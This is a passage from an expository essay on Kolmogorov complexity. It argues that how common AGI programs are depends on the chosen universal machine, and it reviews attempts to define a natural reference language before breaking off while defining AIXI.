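Even for machines that satisfy the theorem, the constant can be any size. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Kolmogorov, who expected "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that *War and Peace* would have practically the same complexity on all of them. Interpreters for very small languages fit his estimate. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* presents a minimal language in which a universal machine takes 232 bits. An interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language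 with eight instructions, takes 829 bits in a version of Tromp's language. Universal machines written in other notations can be longer. Megill's *34-byte Universal Machine* compares another of Tromp's machines, which takes 272 bits, with the one in Roger Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind*, which takes 5,495.

If unreasonable machines are allowed, there is no upper limit on the constant in the invariance theorem, which bounds how much an object's complexity can differ between two universal machines. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that when one string is simpler than another, one can always construct a universal machine that reverses their order. According to *LT^2C^2* (2013), the choice of machine is negligible for arbitrarily long sequences but a fundamental problem for short ones. "Short" here means short compared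 with the constant. For any length, even $10^{100}$ bits, some pair of universal machines has a larger constant, and the theorem gives no useful information about objects whose complexity is below that constant.

A constant of a few hundred bits matters much more for fractions than for lengths. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that an additive constant on complexity becomes a multiplicative constant on probability. A 500-bit difference between two machines in the complexity of a long novel is trivial next to the millions of bits its shortest description probably takes. But 500 bits can change a coin-flip probability by a factor of $2^{500}$, or about $3 \times 10^{150}$.

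### A language in which almost every program is an AGI

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example of a contrived machine. Let $s$ be a record of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary prefix-free machine, random bits produce $s$ with probability about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The contrived machine prints $s$ when its program is the single bit 0. If the program begins with 1, the machine drops that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. Random bits now produce $s$ more than half the time, and every program for the ordinary machine still works with just one extra bit at the front.

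An AGI program can take the place of $s$. Let $V$ be any universal language, let $a$ be an AGI program written in it, and choose a whole number $k$. The interpreter for the new language, which can be called AGI-rich, follows two rules:

- If the file begins with $k$ zeros, remove them and run the rest as a $V$-program.
- Otherwise, ignore the file and run $a$.

With $k = 2$, only two of the eight three-bit files, 000 and 001, begin with two zeros, so the other six run $a$. In general, one in $2^k$ files of a given length begins with $k$ zeros, and no file shorter than $k$ bits does, so at least $1 - 2^{-k}$ of the programs at every length are AGI programs. The coin-flip probability is also at least this high, because the machine can stop reading and run $a$ if it finds a 1 among the first $k$ bits, which happens with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots + 2^{-k} = 1 - 2^{-k}$.

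With $k = 1$, at least half of all programs are AGI programs. With $k = 10$, the share is at least 1,023 in 1,024, and ordinary programs grow by only ten bits, a little more than one character. The language is effectively optimal if $V$ is, because adding $k$ zeros is a translation that always halts. The construction also works under a time limit, because the interpreter reads at most $k$ bits before it starts $a$.

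Therefore, if any AGI program exists, AGI programs are more than a small fraction of all programs in at least one language. The proof doesn't require knowing $a$, although building the language would.

### A language in which almost no program is an AGI

Making AGI programs scarce is even easier. The interpreter for an AGI-poor language runs a file only if it begins with $m$ zeros, where $m$ is a number we choose. It then removes those zeros and runs the rest as a $V$-program. All other files do nothing, so at most $2^{-m}$ of programs can be AGI programs.

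| Language | Share of AGI programs | Added length of an ordinary program |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-rich, $k = 1$ | at least 50% | 1 bit |
| AGI-rich, $k = 10$ | at least 99.9% | 10 bits |
| AGI-poor, $m = 100$ | at most $8 \times 10^{-31}$ | 100 bits (about 13 characters) |

The AGI-poor language makes every kind of program scarce, so among the files that do anything, AGI programs are about as common as they are in $V$. The designer can avoid this by making the files that did nothing play noughts and crosses instead. Every file then does something, except $V$-programs that fail on their own, and the share of AGI programs is still at most $2^{-m}$.

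A designer can even penalise AGI programs alone, if a finite test with a step limit settles which programs qualify. When a file begins with 1, the interpreter tests the rest of the file as a program and runs it only if it fails the test. When a file begins with $m$ zeros, the interpreter runs the rest without testing it. This makes ordinary programs one bit longer and AGI programs $m$ bits longer. This language would be impractical, because the whole test has to run before most programs can start. Delahaye and Zenil imagine something similar for outputs, a universal machine that produces a string of $n$ zeros far less often than any other $n$-bit string. By the coding theorem, the string of zeros would then count as the most complex $n$-bit string.

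If $V$ ignores surplus bits, the share of AGI programs stays above zero for every choice of $m$. An AGI program of $L$ bits in $V$ becomes one of $L + m$ bits in the AGI-poor language, and its padded copies keep the share at $2^{-(L+m)}$ or above. A large enough $m$ therefore makes the share smaller than any given positive number, but for a fixed $m$ the share does not tend to zero as program length grows.

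In a comment on Aaronson's blog post *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, the mathematician John Baez calls some universal machines "goofy". On one such machine, infinitely many programs halt immediately, and on another, every program takes a long time. Baez doubts that we can say much about the average behaviour of programs until someone defines and excludes such machines.

### How far two languages can disagree

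The interpreter argument also limits how much the fraction can change between two given languages. Suppose machine $U$ can run any $V$-program after a header of $c$ bits. Each $V$-program $p$ in a class $A$ then has a counterpart on $U$ that does the same thing and is $|p| + c$ bits long. A coin produces this counterpart with probability $2^{-c} \cdot 2^{-|p|}$. Adding up over the class gives

$$P_U(A) \ge 2^{-c}\, P_V(A).$$

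If $V$ can run $U$'s programs after a header of $c'$ bits, the same reasoning gives an upper bound:

$$2^{-c}\, P_V(A) \;\le\; P_U(A) \;\le\; 2^{c'} P_V(A).$$

Nearly the same rule holds for density, as it did for the paired machines in Schnorr's theorem. The density on $U$ at length $n$ is at least about $2^{-c}$ times the density on $V$ at length $n - c$.

Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter implies that the coin-flip probability of any class of programs in the byte-based version of his language is at least $2^{-829}$, or about $10^{-250}$, times its probability in Brainfuck. Tromp leaves the reverse interpreter as an exercise, so he gives no figure for the bound in the other direction.

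A time limit complicates the comparison, because interpreted programs run more slowly. If $U$ needs up to 50 steps to imitate one step of $V$, the inequality compares AGI programs that meet a limit of $t$ steps on $V$ with those that meet a limit of $50t$ steps plus startup time on $U$.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the two-sided bound for outputs and explains that theorists deal with it by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine and by stating probabilities up to a multiplicative constant. By that standard, theorists cannot claim in general that AGI programs have a coin-flip probability below one in a trillion, because a change of machine can make that claim true or false.

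### The cost of a high fraction

An obvious objection is that the designer of the AGI-rich language cheated, because the high share of AGI programs comes from hiding $a$ in the interpreter. Delahaye and Zenil similarly note that a designer can leave a string's complexity "buried" inside the machine.

The inequality shows exactly what the designer has to pay. If $c'$ is the length of the interpreter that $V$ needs to run the AGI-rich language $U$, then

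$$c' \ge \log_2 \frac{P_U(A)}{P_V(A)}.$$

Suppose AGI programs have a coin-flip probability of $2^{-10{,}000}$ in $V$ and at least $\tfrac12$ in the AGI-rich language. Each bit of the interpreter can at most double the probability, so the interpreter must be at least 9,999 bits long.

So no language with a 1,000-bit interpreter in $V$ can raise the probability above $2^{-9{,}000}$. If AGI programs are rare enough in one language, they are also rare in every language that has a short interpreter in it, though not in every possible language.

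The reply works less well against a low fraction. To run the AGI-poor language, $V$ needs only an interpreter that counts $m$ zeros. If $m$ is a million, the interpreter needs about 40 bits to encode $m$ in a self-delimiting way, plus a constant for the counting. Adding these bits lowers the probability by a factor of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Making AGI programs scarce takes far fewer bits than making them common, so a short interpreter is no evidence that the language wasn't contrived to give a low fraction.

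Müller's two machines suggest testing whether a language is contrived by how many bits other machines need to emulate it. His contrived machine needs one extra bit to emulate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to emulate the contrived one. This test would not flag the AGI-poor language as contrived, because $V$ can emulate it with few bits, although the AGI-poor language needs $m$ bits to emulate $V$.

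The reply also depends on treating $V$ as the starting point. If we start from the AGI-rich language instead, AGI programs are already common, and an interpreter for $V$ takes only $k$ bits. Saying that only the AGI-rich language has its share of AGI programs built in by design therefore requires a reason to prefer $V$. Attempts to define a natural programming language aim to provide such a reason.

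Everyday languages have this problem too. Python's interpreter takes up megabytes, so a 10,000-bit AGI program could sit inside it unnoticed. In the comments on his post, Aaronson accepts the dependence on the machine as a legitimate criticism of Kolmogorov complexity. But he says that in practice the constant is usually not unreasonably large, and much smaller than $6 \times 10^{23}$, the number of particles in a mole. That bound is sensible for the entropy of a cup of coffee, the subject of his posts, but far too loose for AGI programs, because any program that fits on a computer is shorter than that.

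### Fitting a language to useful programs

People can have innocent reasons for choosing a language that makes particular programs short. Obermeyer (2007), in *Mapping the space of Programs, Searching the space of Languages*, wanted to map how small programs relate to one another. A map of 12,000 programs took a gigabyte of memory and a month of computing, and the time grows with the cube of the number of programs. A language in which the interesting programs are small would make better use of the limited memory and computing time.

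Obermeyer treats a language as a weighted set of basic programs. His example has three basic programs, S, K and J, each with weight 1/6, and applying one program to another has weight 1/2. Repeated draws with these weights produce a random program, and a program's complexity is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. K takes two inputs and returns the first, so $Kxy = x$, and S follows the rule $Sxyz = xz(yz)$. The program $SKK$ returns its input, because $SKKx = Kx(Kx) = x$. It uses three basic programs and two applications, so its probability is $(1/6)^3 \times (1/2)^2 = 1/864$ and its complexity is 9.8 bits.

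Suppose someone adds this identity program to the basic set and gives all four basic programs weight 1/8. The identity then takes 3 bits, but S, K and J each go from 2.6 bits to 3. Programs that use the identity often become shorter, and many others become longer. The weights have to add up to 1, so no language can shorten every program.

Because the weights vary continuously, Obermeyer proposes to find good ones by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that improves the result fastest. The aim is to reduce the complexity of the interesting programs in a training set. In the abstract of the talk, Obermeyer assigns each function a measure of usefulness and looks for a language in which the most useful functions have the simplest programs.

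The designer of the AGI-rich language does the same thing with a list of one program. If the only entry on Obermeyer's list were $a$, the best language would make $a$ a basic program and give it nearly all the weight. A long and varied list prevents this, because a language that made every entry a basic program could give each only a little weight. A language does better by shortening the parts that many entries share.

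One could check whether a fitted language has picked up such shared structure by leaving some useful programs out of the training set. If the language shortens those too, it has captured something general, and a higher share of AGI programs in it would be less suspicious. If it shortens only the programs in the training set, it is just storing them. Obermeyer ends the talk by asking what the training set should contain. Using existing software would make AGI programs more common only to the extent that AGI programs are built from the same parts as that software.

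### Languages with large libraries

Programmers already adapt their languages to make useful programs shorter when they write libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that a program can call by name. Daniel Franke, another commenter on Aaronson's post, gives the example of Feigenbaum's constants, two numbers from chaos theory. The shortest Common Lisp program that prints them is not trivial, but a single call is enough in an extension of Common Lisp whose standard library already has a function that prints them. If a standard library contained an AGI program, a ten-character (80-bit) line such as `import agi` could be enough to run it, however long the AGI program itself was.

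In *Software Libraries and Their Reuse*, Veldhuizen analyses libraries as a way of compressing programs. He models a field of programming as a probability distribution over the programs that people in it set out to write, and measures their diversity with a number $H$ between 0 and 1. Information theory limits how far random data can be compressed on average, so programs of $s$ bits can't shrink below about $Hs$ bits on average, and a library can supply at most a share $1 - H$ of their code. If $H = 0.3$, for example, programs of a million bits can shrink to an average of about 300,000 bits at best.

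The limit applies to the average over a whole field, so a library can still reduce one particular program to a few characters. Libraries usually don't do this, because programmers write them for common tasks. Veldhuizen counted references to library subroutines on several Unix systems and found that the $n$th most popular subroutine gets roughly $1/n$ as many references as the most popular. In his model, programmers who want to write as little code as possible produce a pattern close to this.

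A library built this way shortens many different programs by a moderate amount, whereas the AGI-rich interpreter shortens one program enormously. For example, code for multiplying matrices would probably shorten many AGI programs and a lot of other software. But the inequality from the previous sections applies equally to both cases. Whatever a library contains, it can raise the coin-flip probability of AGI programs by a factor of at most $2^c$, where $c$ is the number of bits needed to add the library to the original language.

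### Language models as interpreters

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text. Giving it different prompts to set it different tasks resembles giving an interpreter different programs to run. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that the resemblance can be exact by constructing a single Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt.

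In their proof, a prompt is a list of simple instructions for a machine with two tapes: move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current bit, or halt. The network executes the instructions and records the steps in the text it generates, so it can work out the state of the tapes at any point. A computation that takes $t$ steps on an ordinary machine takes at most on the order of $t \log t$ steps of generated text. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the numbers inside the network need more digits as the computation gets longer.

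Qiu and colleagues set this network's weights by hand. Its prompts are low-level code, so there is no reason to expect an AGI program to be shorter as a prompt than on a Turing machine. A model trained on large amounts of text is a different kind of interpreter, because short prompts in plain English can use the abilities it acquired in training. If such a model, with software that lets it act, could perform as an AGI when given the right prompt, then a sentence of 50 characters (400 bits) might be an AGI program in the language of prompts. Many other prompts would probably work too, though random strings might not.

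The abilities would be in the weights, as $a$ is in the interpreter of the AGI-rich language. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights is an interpreter of 16 trillion bits. So even if half of all prompts produced an AGI, the coin-flip probability of an AGI in an ordinary language could still be as low as about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

Developers find these weights by gradient descent, however, rather than writing them by hand. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to its training text, which shortens the code needed to describe that text using the model, much as Obermeyer's method shortens the programs in a training set. The model also performs tasks that are not in its training text, which is the kind of evidence that would distinguish a language with general structure from one that only stores its examples. But the bound on the fraction depends only on the interpreter's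 length, so it is the same whether the developers trained the weights or copied them from a finished AGI.

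## Attempts to single out a natural programming language

A language can be called contrived only relative to some starting language $V$. If some principle picked out $V$, or even a small family of candidates, it would at least roughly determine the share of AGI programs. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls the search for "natural" universal machines the most important open problem in his field and probably the hardest. Delahaye and Zenil hope for natural programming languages that also agree on which of two strings is simpler.

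Hutter suggests listing desirable properties and showing that some machine has them all, but the properties used so far exclude very few languages. For example, the AGI-rich language is effectively optimal whenever $V$ is. The more ambitious proposals are based on how easily languages imitate one another.

### A random walk over machines

Müller tried to avoid choosing a machine by averaging over all universal machines, with a weight $\mu(U)$ for each machine $U$. For a class $A$, the average would be

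$$P(A) = \sum_U \mu(U)\, P_U(A).$$

The weights should be small for contrived machines, which are hard to imitate. Müller gets the weights from a random walk between machines. After a machine reads the first bit of its program, it behaves like another machine whose program is the remaining bits. If $U$ is universal, at least one of the two machines it can turn into is also universal. The walk moves to the universal one, or chooses by coin toss if both are universal.

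On Müller's contrived machine from the previous section, the program 0 outputs a million-bit string. The walk goes straight from this machine to the ordinary one, because after a 0 the contrived machine can no longer run other programs. To return, the walk would need coin flips that produce a description of the million-bit string. So it should spend almost all its time at the ordinary machine, as desired.

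The weights would be the long-run share of time that the walk spends at each machine. Such a stationary distribution satisfies

$$\mu(U) = \sum_V \mu(V)\, p(V \to U),$$

where $p(V \to U)$ is the probability that one step leads from $V$ to $U$. Müller proved that no such distribution exists on the set of all universal machines.

The proof uses a machine $M_1$ that cuts its input into successive blocks of 1, 2, 3, … bits. When it finds a block of all zeros, it runs the rest of the input on an ordinary universal machine $U$. If it finds none, it prints a 1 for each complete block. Let $M_i$ be the machine $M_1$ becomes after reading $i-1$ blocks, none of them all zeros. Every $M_i$ is universal, because after reading $i$ zeros it runs the rest of its input on $U$. The machines are all different, because each prints a different number of ones on an empty input.

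From $M_i$, the walk reaches $U$ with probability $2^{-i}$ and otherwise goes on to $M_{i+1}$. The probability that it never reaches $U$ is therefore

$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots \approx 0.289.$$

More than a quarter of the walks that start at $M_1$ move along the sequence forever. The walk can also get from any universal machine to any other. Together, these facts imply that the walk eventually leaves every machine for good, and that each machine's long-run share is zero.

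An AGI-poor language that requires $m$ zeros delays the walk for $m$ steps, because it stops being universal as soon as it reads a 1. If $m = 2^j$, then $V$ can imitate the language after a header of about $2\log_2 j + c$ bits, where $c$ is a constant. The walk's average return time to $V$ is therefore at least about $2^{j-c}/j^2$ steps. This holds for every $j$, so the average is infinite, which is enough to rule out a stationary distribution.

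Müller shows that the method can work on a restricted set of machines. The set is defined by a universal machine $U$ and a reset word of, say, ten bits, and it contains only machines that turn into $U$ whenever the reset word appears in their input. From any machine in the set, the next ten bits are the reset word with probability at least $1/1{,}024$, so the walk keeps returning to $U$ and a stationary distribution exists. But this distribution depends on the reset word and on $U$, so someone still has to choose a machine.

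Müller also gives a more general reason to expect such attempts to fail. Given any set of machines with a stationary distribution, one can shuffle their outputs so that each machine prints, for example, 01000 wherever it used to print 10111. The shuffled machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so they have the same stationary distribution, which therefore gives no reason to call either set more natural. Müller compares the shuffle to a change of notation, such as listing the velocities of gas particles before their positions, and concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

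This argument is less convincing for agents, because a shuffle that turns a good chess player into a bad one is more than a change of notation. But it still applies to any method based only on which machines imitate which. If the machines print the texts of agents, a shuffle can swap AGI programs for useless ones without changing which machines imitate which.

### Almond's low-level languages

The writer Paul Almond proposed a related procedure for deciding which languages are "low-level", meaning that they take little code to implement in other languages. One starts with any language and lists all its programs of up to $N$ bits that are interpreters for some language. One then does the same in each of the languages on the list, and repeats this many times. A language's score is the average difficulty of implementing it in the languages on the final list, as $N$ goes to infinity. Almond hoped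 that the score would not depend on the starting language.

It does depend on it, as a family of languages $X_8, X_9, X_{10}, \ldots$ shows. The programs of $X_n$ follow three rules:

- The empty program is an interpreter for $X_8$.
- If a program begins with $n$ zeros, the rest of it is a program in an ordinary language.
- Every other program is an interpreter for $X_{n+1}$.

Suppose the procedure starts from $X_8$. At most one in $2^n$ of the programs of $X_n$ leads out of the family, and these fractions add up to at most $1/256 + 1/512 + \cdots = 1/128$. The empty program is only one of the programs of up to $N$ bits, so it hardly matters when $N$ is large. More than 99% of the final list therefore belongs to the family. Every member implements $X_8$ with the empty program, so $X_8$ comes out as the lowest-level language. If the empty program were an interpreter for the AGI-rich language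 instead, that language would come out as the lowest-level one. The counterexample works for the same reason as Müller's proof, because the chance of escape shrinks so fast along the sequence that most paths never escape.

An obvious repair is to give short interpreters more weight, for example $4^{-\ell}$ for a program of $\ell$ bits. The empty program then has half the total weight, so half of the family's weight returns to $X_8$ in every round. About $1/65{,}536$ of the weight at $X_8$ also leaves the family each round, so the family's weight shrinks toward zero.

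The repair fails for a modified family of languages. In the new $X_n$, a program is an interpreter for $X_8$ if it begins with at least $n$ but fewer than $2n$ zeros, and an interpreter for a language outside the family if it begins with $2n$ or more. The chance of returning to $X_8$ now shrinks along the sequence too, so most of the weight keeps moving along the sequence forever. The weight that these languages give to interpreters for $X_8$ shrinks much more slowly than the weight they give to any outside language, so $X_8$ still scores better than any outside language. Taking each language's best score over all starting languages doesn't help either, because every language takes almost no code to implement in some contrived starting language.

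### Short interpreters in both directions

A simpler test goes back to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes it as an assumption that, for any two natural languages, a single short program in one can interpret every program in the other. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), the test requires that the reference machine and the candidate each have a short interpreter for the other.

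Both halves are necessary. With $V$ as the reference, the AGI-rich language easily passes the second half but fails the first, because an interpreter for it written in $V$ must be long. The AGI-poor language with $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ passes the first half but fails the second.

If the test allows interpreters of up to 500 bits, the two-sided bound from the previous section applies to every language that passes. If AGI programs have a coin-flip probability of $2^{-10{,}000}$ in $V$, their probability in each of these languages is between $2^{-10{,}500}$ and $2^{-9{,}500}$. AGI programs are extremely rare throughout this huge range. But if their probability in $V$ is $2^{-300}$, the upper bound is greater than 1, so AGI programs could be common in some of the languages. The test can therefore support a claim of rarity only if the shortest AGI program is much longer than the interpreters allowed.

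The test also needs a reference machine, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* points out that choosing one raises the same problem again. If the AGI-rich language were the reference, its minor variants would pass and $V$ would fail. The test can identify groups of languages that can imitate one another using short programs, but every language belongs to such a group, and the test provides no basis for choosing between these groups.

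*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reaches the same conclusion about the reference machine. It suggests ruling out machines by their consequences, starting with some that it builds to mislead AIXI. It also lists the interpreter lengths of the machines it builds. Using this approach to measure how rare AGI programs are risks being circular, because excluding a language for making AGI programs common would assume the answer.

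### Very small languages

One could also choose a reference language so small that its definition has no room for a hidden AGI program. Binary lambda calculus, Tromp's language from the previous section, has only three kinds of expression. The bits 00 begin a function, 01 applies one expression to another, and $i$ ones followed by a zero refer to the $i$th variable, counting outward from the innermost function. The program 0010 is therefore the function that returns its input. Some mathematical objects have very short programs. For example, a 167-bit program produces the infinite sequence that marks which numbers are prime.

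*Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) presents the small size of its interpreters as a demonstration that the languages are simple. The 232-bit universal machine is a self-interpreter, which means it is written in the language it interprets. But a self-interpreter can be short even if the language has a complex program built in. If a designer added an instruction to binary lambda calculus that runs a 10,000-bit AGI program, the new self-interpreter would need only a few more bits, because it could handle the new instruction by using that same instruction.

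An interpreter written in another language is better evidence, since it would have to contain any AGI program built into binary lambda calculus. The website of the International Obfuscated C Code Contest has an interpreter for binary lambda calculus in 650 bytes of C, or 5,200 bits. This is more than 20 times as long as the self-interpreter, but too short to contain an incompressible program of 10,000 bits. Binary lambda calculus therefore has no such program built in, assuming that C doesn't either.

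There are also many small languages to choose from. Tromp proves that in binary lambda calculus, the complexity of a pair of objects is at most 657 bits more than the complexity of the first plus that of the second given a shortest program for the first. His bound for the same inequality in his version of combinatory logic, another minimal language, was 1,876 bits. Shorter programs might narrow the gap, but when program length appears in the exponent of a probability, a difference of over a thousand bits changes that probability by a factor of more than 2^1000.

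Fixing a language at least lets us prove specific numbers. Tromp found that when his universal machine reads random bits, the probability that it ever finishes computing an output is between $1/32$ and $1/8$. The probability that random bits make it print an AGI program in binary lambda calculus is therefore below $1/8$. This bound holds however long such programs are, but it is much too weak to show that they are rare.

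### Whether some optimal machines are better than others

Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, examine whether a stricter definition could narrow the choice. They compare two requirements from the 1960s. Kolmogorov's is optimality, which limits only how much longer an object's shortest program can be than on another machine. Solomonoff's is universality in a stricter sense than usual. For every machine $V$, there must be a header $v$ such that

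$$U(vp) = V(p) \quad \text{for every program } p,$$

where either both sides are defined and equal or neither is defined. Every machine that is universal in this sense is optimal, but the reverse is false. For example, an optimal machine can reject all programs of odd length, since adding either 1 or 01 to the front gives any program an even length. A Solomonoff-universal machine can't do this. When it imitates a machine that halts on every input, it has to accept every string that begins with the corresponding header.

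Their Proposition 1 shows that the stricter requirement does not change which complexities are possible. For every optimal machine $D$, there is a Solomonoff-universal machine $U$ on which every string has exactly the same complexity as on $D$. The proof uses the fact that a program beginning with many zeros is never the shortest for its output. If a program has $n$ bits and begins with $d$ zeros, one can describe it in about $n - d + 2\log_2 d + c$ bits by stating $d$ and copying the rest, which is less than $n$ for large enough $d$. The programs that begin with $d$ zeros can therefore be reassigned, and $U$ runs whatever follows the zeros as a program for some universal machine. If $d$ is large enough, these new programs don't give any string a shorter description than it has on $D$.

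However, the complexities of all strings do not determine how common each output is among long programs. One of the previous constructions is an optimal machine on which each output's share of programs tends to zero. Proposition 1 turns it into a Solomonoff-universal machine with identical complexities, on which every output keeps a positive share because the machine is effectively optimal.

Propositions 2 and 3 extend the result to prefix-free machines, with and without an additional input. Bauwens and colleagues leave open the case of machines that take an additional input and keep the same output when bits are added to the end of a program. Neither requirement comes close to selecting one complexity function. Some Solomonoff-universal machines give only even complexities, and others give only odd ones.

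Bauwens and colleagues also discuss the possible benefits of agreeing on a specific language. The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed one in the 1970s, hoping that complexities measured in it would differ from those measured in other natural languages by at most a few hundred bits. He added that where complexity appears in an exponent, as it does in coin-flip probability, a practically acceptable difference would be only tens of bits. Bauwens and colleagues know of no one who later used Levin's language.

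They themselves expect much larger differences. On computers with 32 kilobytes of memory, an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal could fit in a few kilobytes, which suggests constants of $10^4$ to $10^5$ bits. They call this a rough analogy, and the 829-bit Brainfuck interpreter shows that much smaller constants are possible for tiny languages. But if the test with interpreters in both directions must allow 100,000 bits for ordinary languages to pass, it can show that AGI programs are rare in all the languages that pass only if the shortest AGI program in the reference language is well over 100,000 bits long.

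In Proposition 5, they take the opposite approach and design a machine to have small constants. They start from an ordinary optimal machine and reserve a different ten-bit header for each useful operation. With one header, the machine runs an ordinary program. With another, it runs a program and then applies a chosen function to the output, so applying that function never adds more than ten bits to an object's complexity. There is room for about a hundred such functions, which the designer chooses to suit the theorems that need small constants.

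This is useful for getting explicit numbers out of proofs, which is the purpose of the proposition. It also shows that small constants are poor evidence that a language is natural. A designer could make one of the hundred functions ignore its input and return an AGI program. That program would then have a description at most ten bits longer than the simplest string's, and the language would still have all the other small constants.

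### Whether evidence makes the choice harmless

People who use universal priors to make predictions often reply that the choice of machine matters less as more data come in. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of someone who has seen ten zeros and wants to predict the next bit. On a natural machine, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so the prediction is 0. On a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter, and the prediction may be 1.

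The invariance theorem limits how long such a disagreement can last. If $U$ can imitate $U'$ after a header of $c$ bits, the probability of any data under $U$ is at least $2^{-c}$ times its probability under $U'$. If a predictor's total error is measured as $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the data, the error with $U$ is therefore at most $c$ bits greater than with $U'$, no matter how long the data are. With $c = 1{,}000$ and a million bits of data, the extra error from choosing $U$ averages at most a thousandth of a bit per bit of data.

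This is reassuring only if $c$ is small compared with the amount of data. A person who took in ten megabytes a second for thirty years would receive about $8 \times 10^{16}$ bits, far more than the length of any interpreter in common use. But the theorem allows $c$ to be even larger than that. For any finite amount of data, there is a machine on which the shortest program that fits the data then does something absurd.

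Neth grants the long-run agreement for the sake of argument but points out that nobody can compute these priors. In practice people would have to use computable approximations, and two approximations need not come to agree. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. As in Legg's proof, one gets the sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the measure gives probability at most 1/2. A second measure may give that sequence a positive probability. For example, the measure for a fair coin gives probability zero to an endless run of zeros, while another measure might give it probability 1. If all the data are zeros, the first measure will always give the next 0 probability 1/2, and the second will always give it probability 1.

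If we accepted only approximations that agree about which sequences have probability zero, they would all rule out some computable sequence in advance, but Solomonoff's method was meant to be able to learn any computable pattern. Neth concludes that the method's supporters have to give up either guaranteed agreement or practical use. This is a strong objection to the claim that the method is objective, though it doesn't show that reasonable approximations would disagree about the data people actually encounter.

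The reply from evidence fails for a simpler reason when it is applied to the rarity of AGI programs. Observations change which hypotheses about the world are probable, but not how many strings of a given length are AGI programs in a given language. More observations therefore don't narrow the gap between the share of AGI programs in the AGI-rich language and the share in the AGI-poor one.

### Treating the machine as a prior

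Another response is to accept that choosing the machine is a matter of judgment. In his later work, Solomonoff treated this choice as a way to include prior knowledge. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg likewise argues that Solomonoff's method is a form of Bayesian prediction, which requires choosing a prior over computable hypotheses, and that it does not justify a preference for simplicity.

A preference for shorter programs is partly unavoidable. In any probability distribution, at most a million programs can each have a probability of one in a million or more, so almost all long programs must have tiny probabilities. But someone can still assign higher probabilities to longer programs than to shorter ones up to any finite length, so the argument gives no reason to choose one language over another.

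A prior is supposed to come before the evidence, so it is a problem to choose the machine to fit what is already known, for example by choosing Python because the known laws of physics appear to have fairly short Python programs. People who can adjust the machine freely can also make any prediction the most probable one. Restricting the choice to "simple" machines requires a measure of simplicity, and the usual measure is the length of a machine's interpreter on another machine, which must also be chosen. Intelligent beings everywhere might agree on what is simple, but Python and C may look natural to people because people designed them.

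*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) describes a more explicit way to include knowledge, which is to put everything one knows on an extra input tape and measure the length of programs that can read it. If the tape held the source code of common interpreters, a machine could switch to any of those languages by pointing to the right place on the tape, which might take a few dozen bits instead of thousands. Estimates of how rare AGI programs are would then differ much less between ordinary languages. But this would change the question, because a program that can read a large part of human knowledge may need far fewer bits of its own to be an AGI. A contrived machine could also still ignore the tape.

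Even if the choice of machine is a judgment, the share of AGI programs on each machine is an objective fact. Someone who measures program lengths in Python and someone who uses the AGI-rich language can agree on both shares. They disagree about which language to use when they say that AGI programs are rare.

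## Proofs that an agent's intelligence score depends on the reference machine

The Legg-Hutter score, the best-known formal intelligence score, depends on the reference machine, so people would have to agree on a machine before they could use the score to settle which programs count as AGI programs. On some universal machines, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can, and an agent designed to get the top score can score near the bottom.

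### The Legg-Hutter score and AIXI

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Their formal version, which they develop at length in their 2007 paper, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $E$ is a set of computable environments, $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment $\mu$ on the reference machine, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ in $\mu$. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million, and each further bit halves the weight.

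Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so they don't have to choose a discount rate, which would make later rewards count for less. If each reward counts 5% less than the one before, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, but some tasks require longer plans.

They use the score to rank a few simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, and usually picks the best, scores higher. An agent that also remembers the previous step can exploit an environment that rewards alternating between two actions. One that plans two steps ahead can learn to use a playground slide, where climbing earns nothing but sliding down on the next step earns 16 times the reward for resting. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below even the simplest learner, because chess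 is a single environment with a small weight.

AIXI gets the highest score. To define it, take a universal prior, which gives every environment $\nu$ a positive weight $w_\nu$, with weights that add up to at most 1. The weighted average of all the environments is called the universal mixture:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

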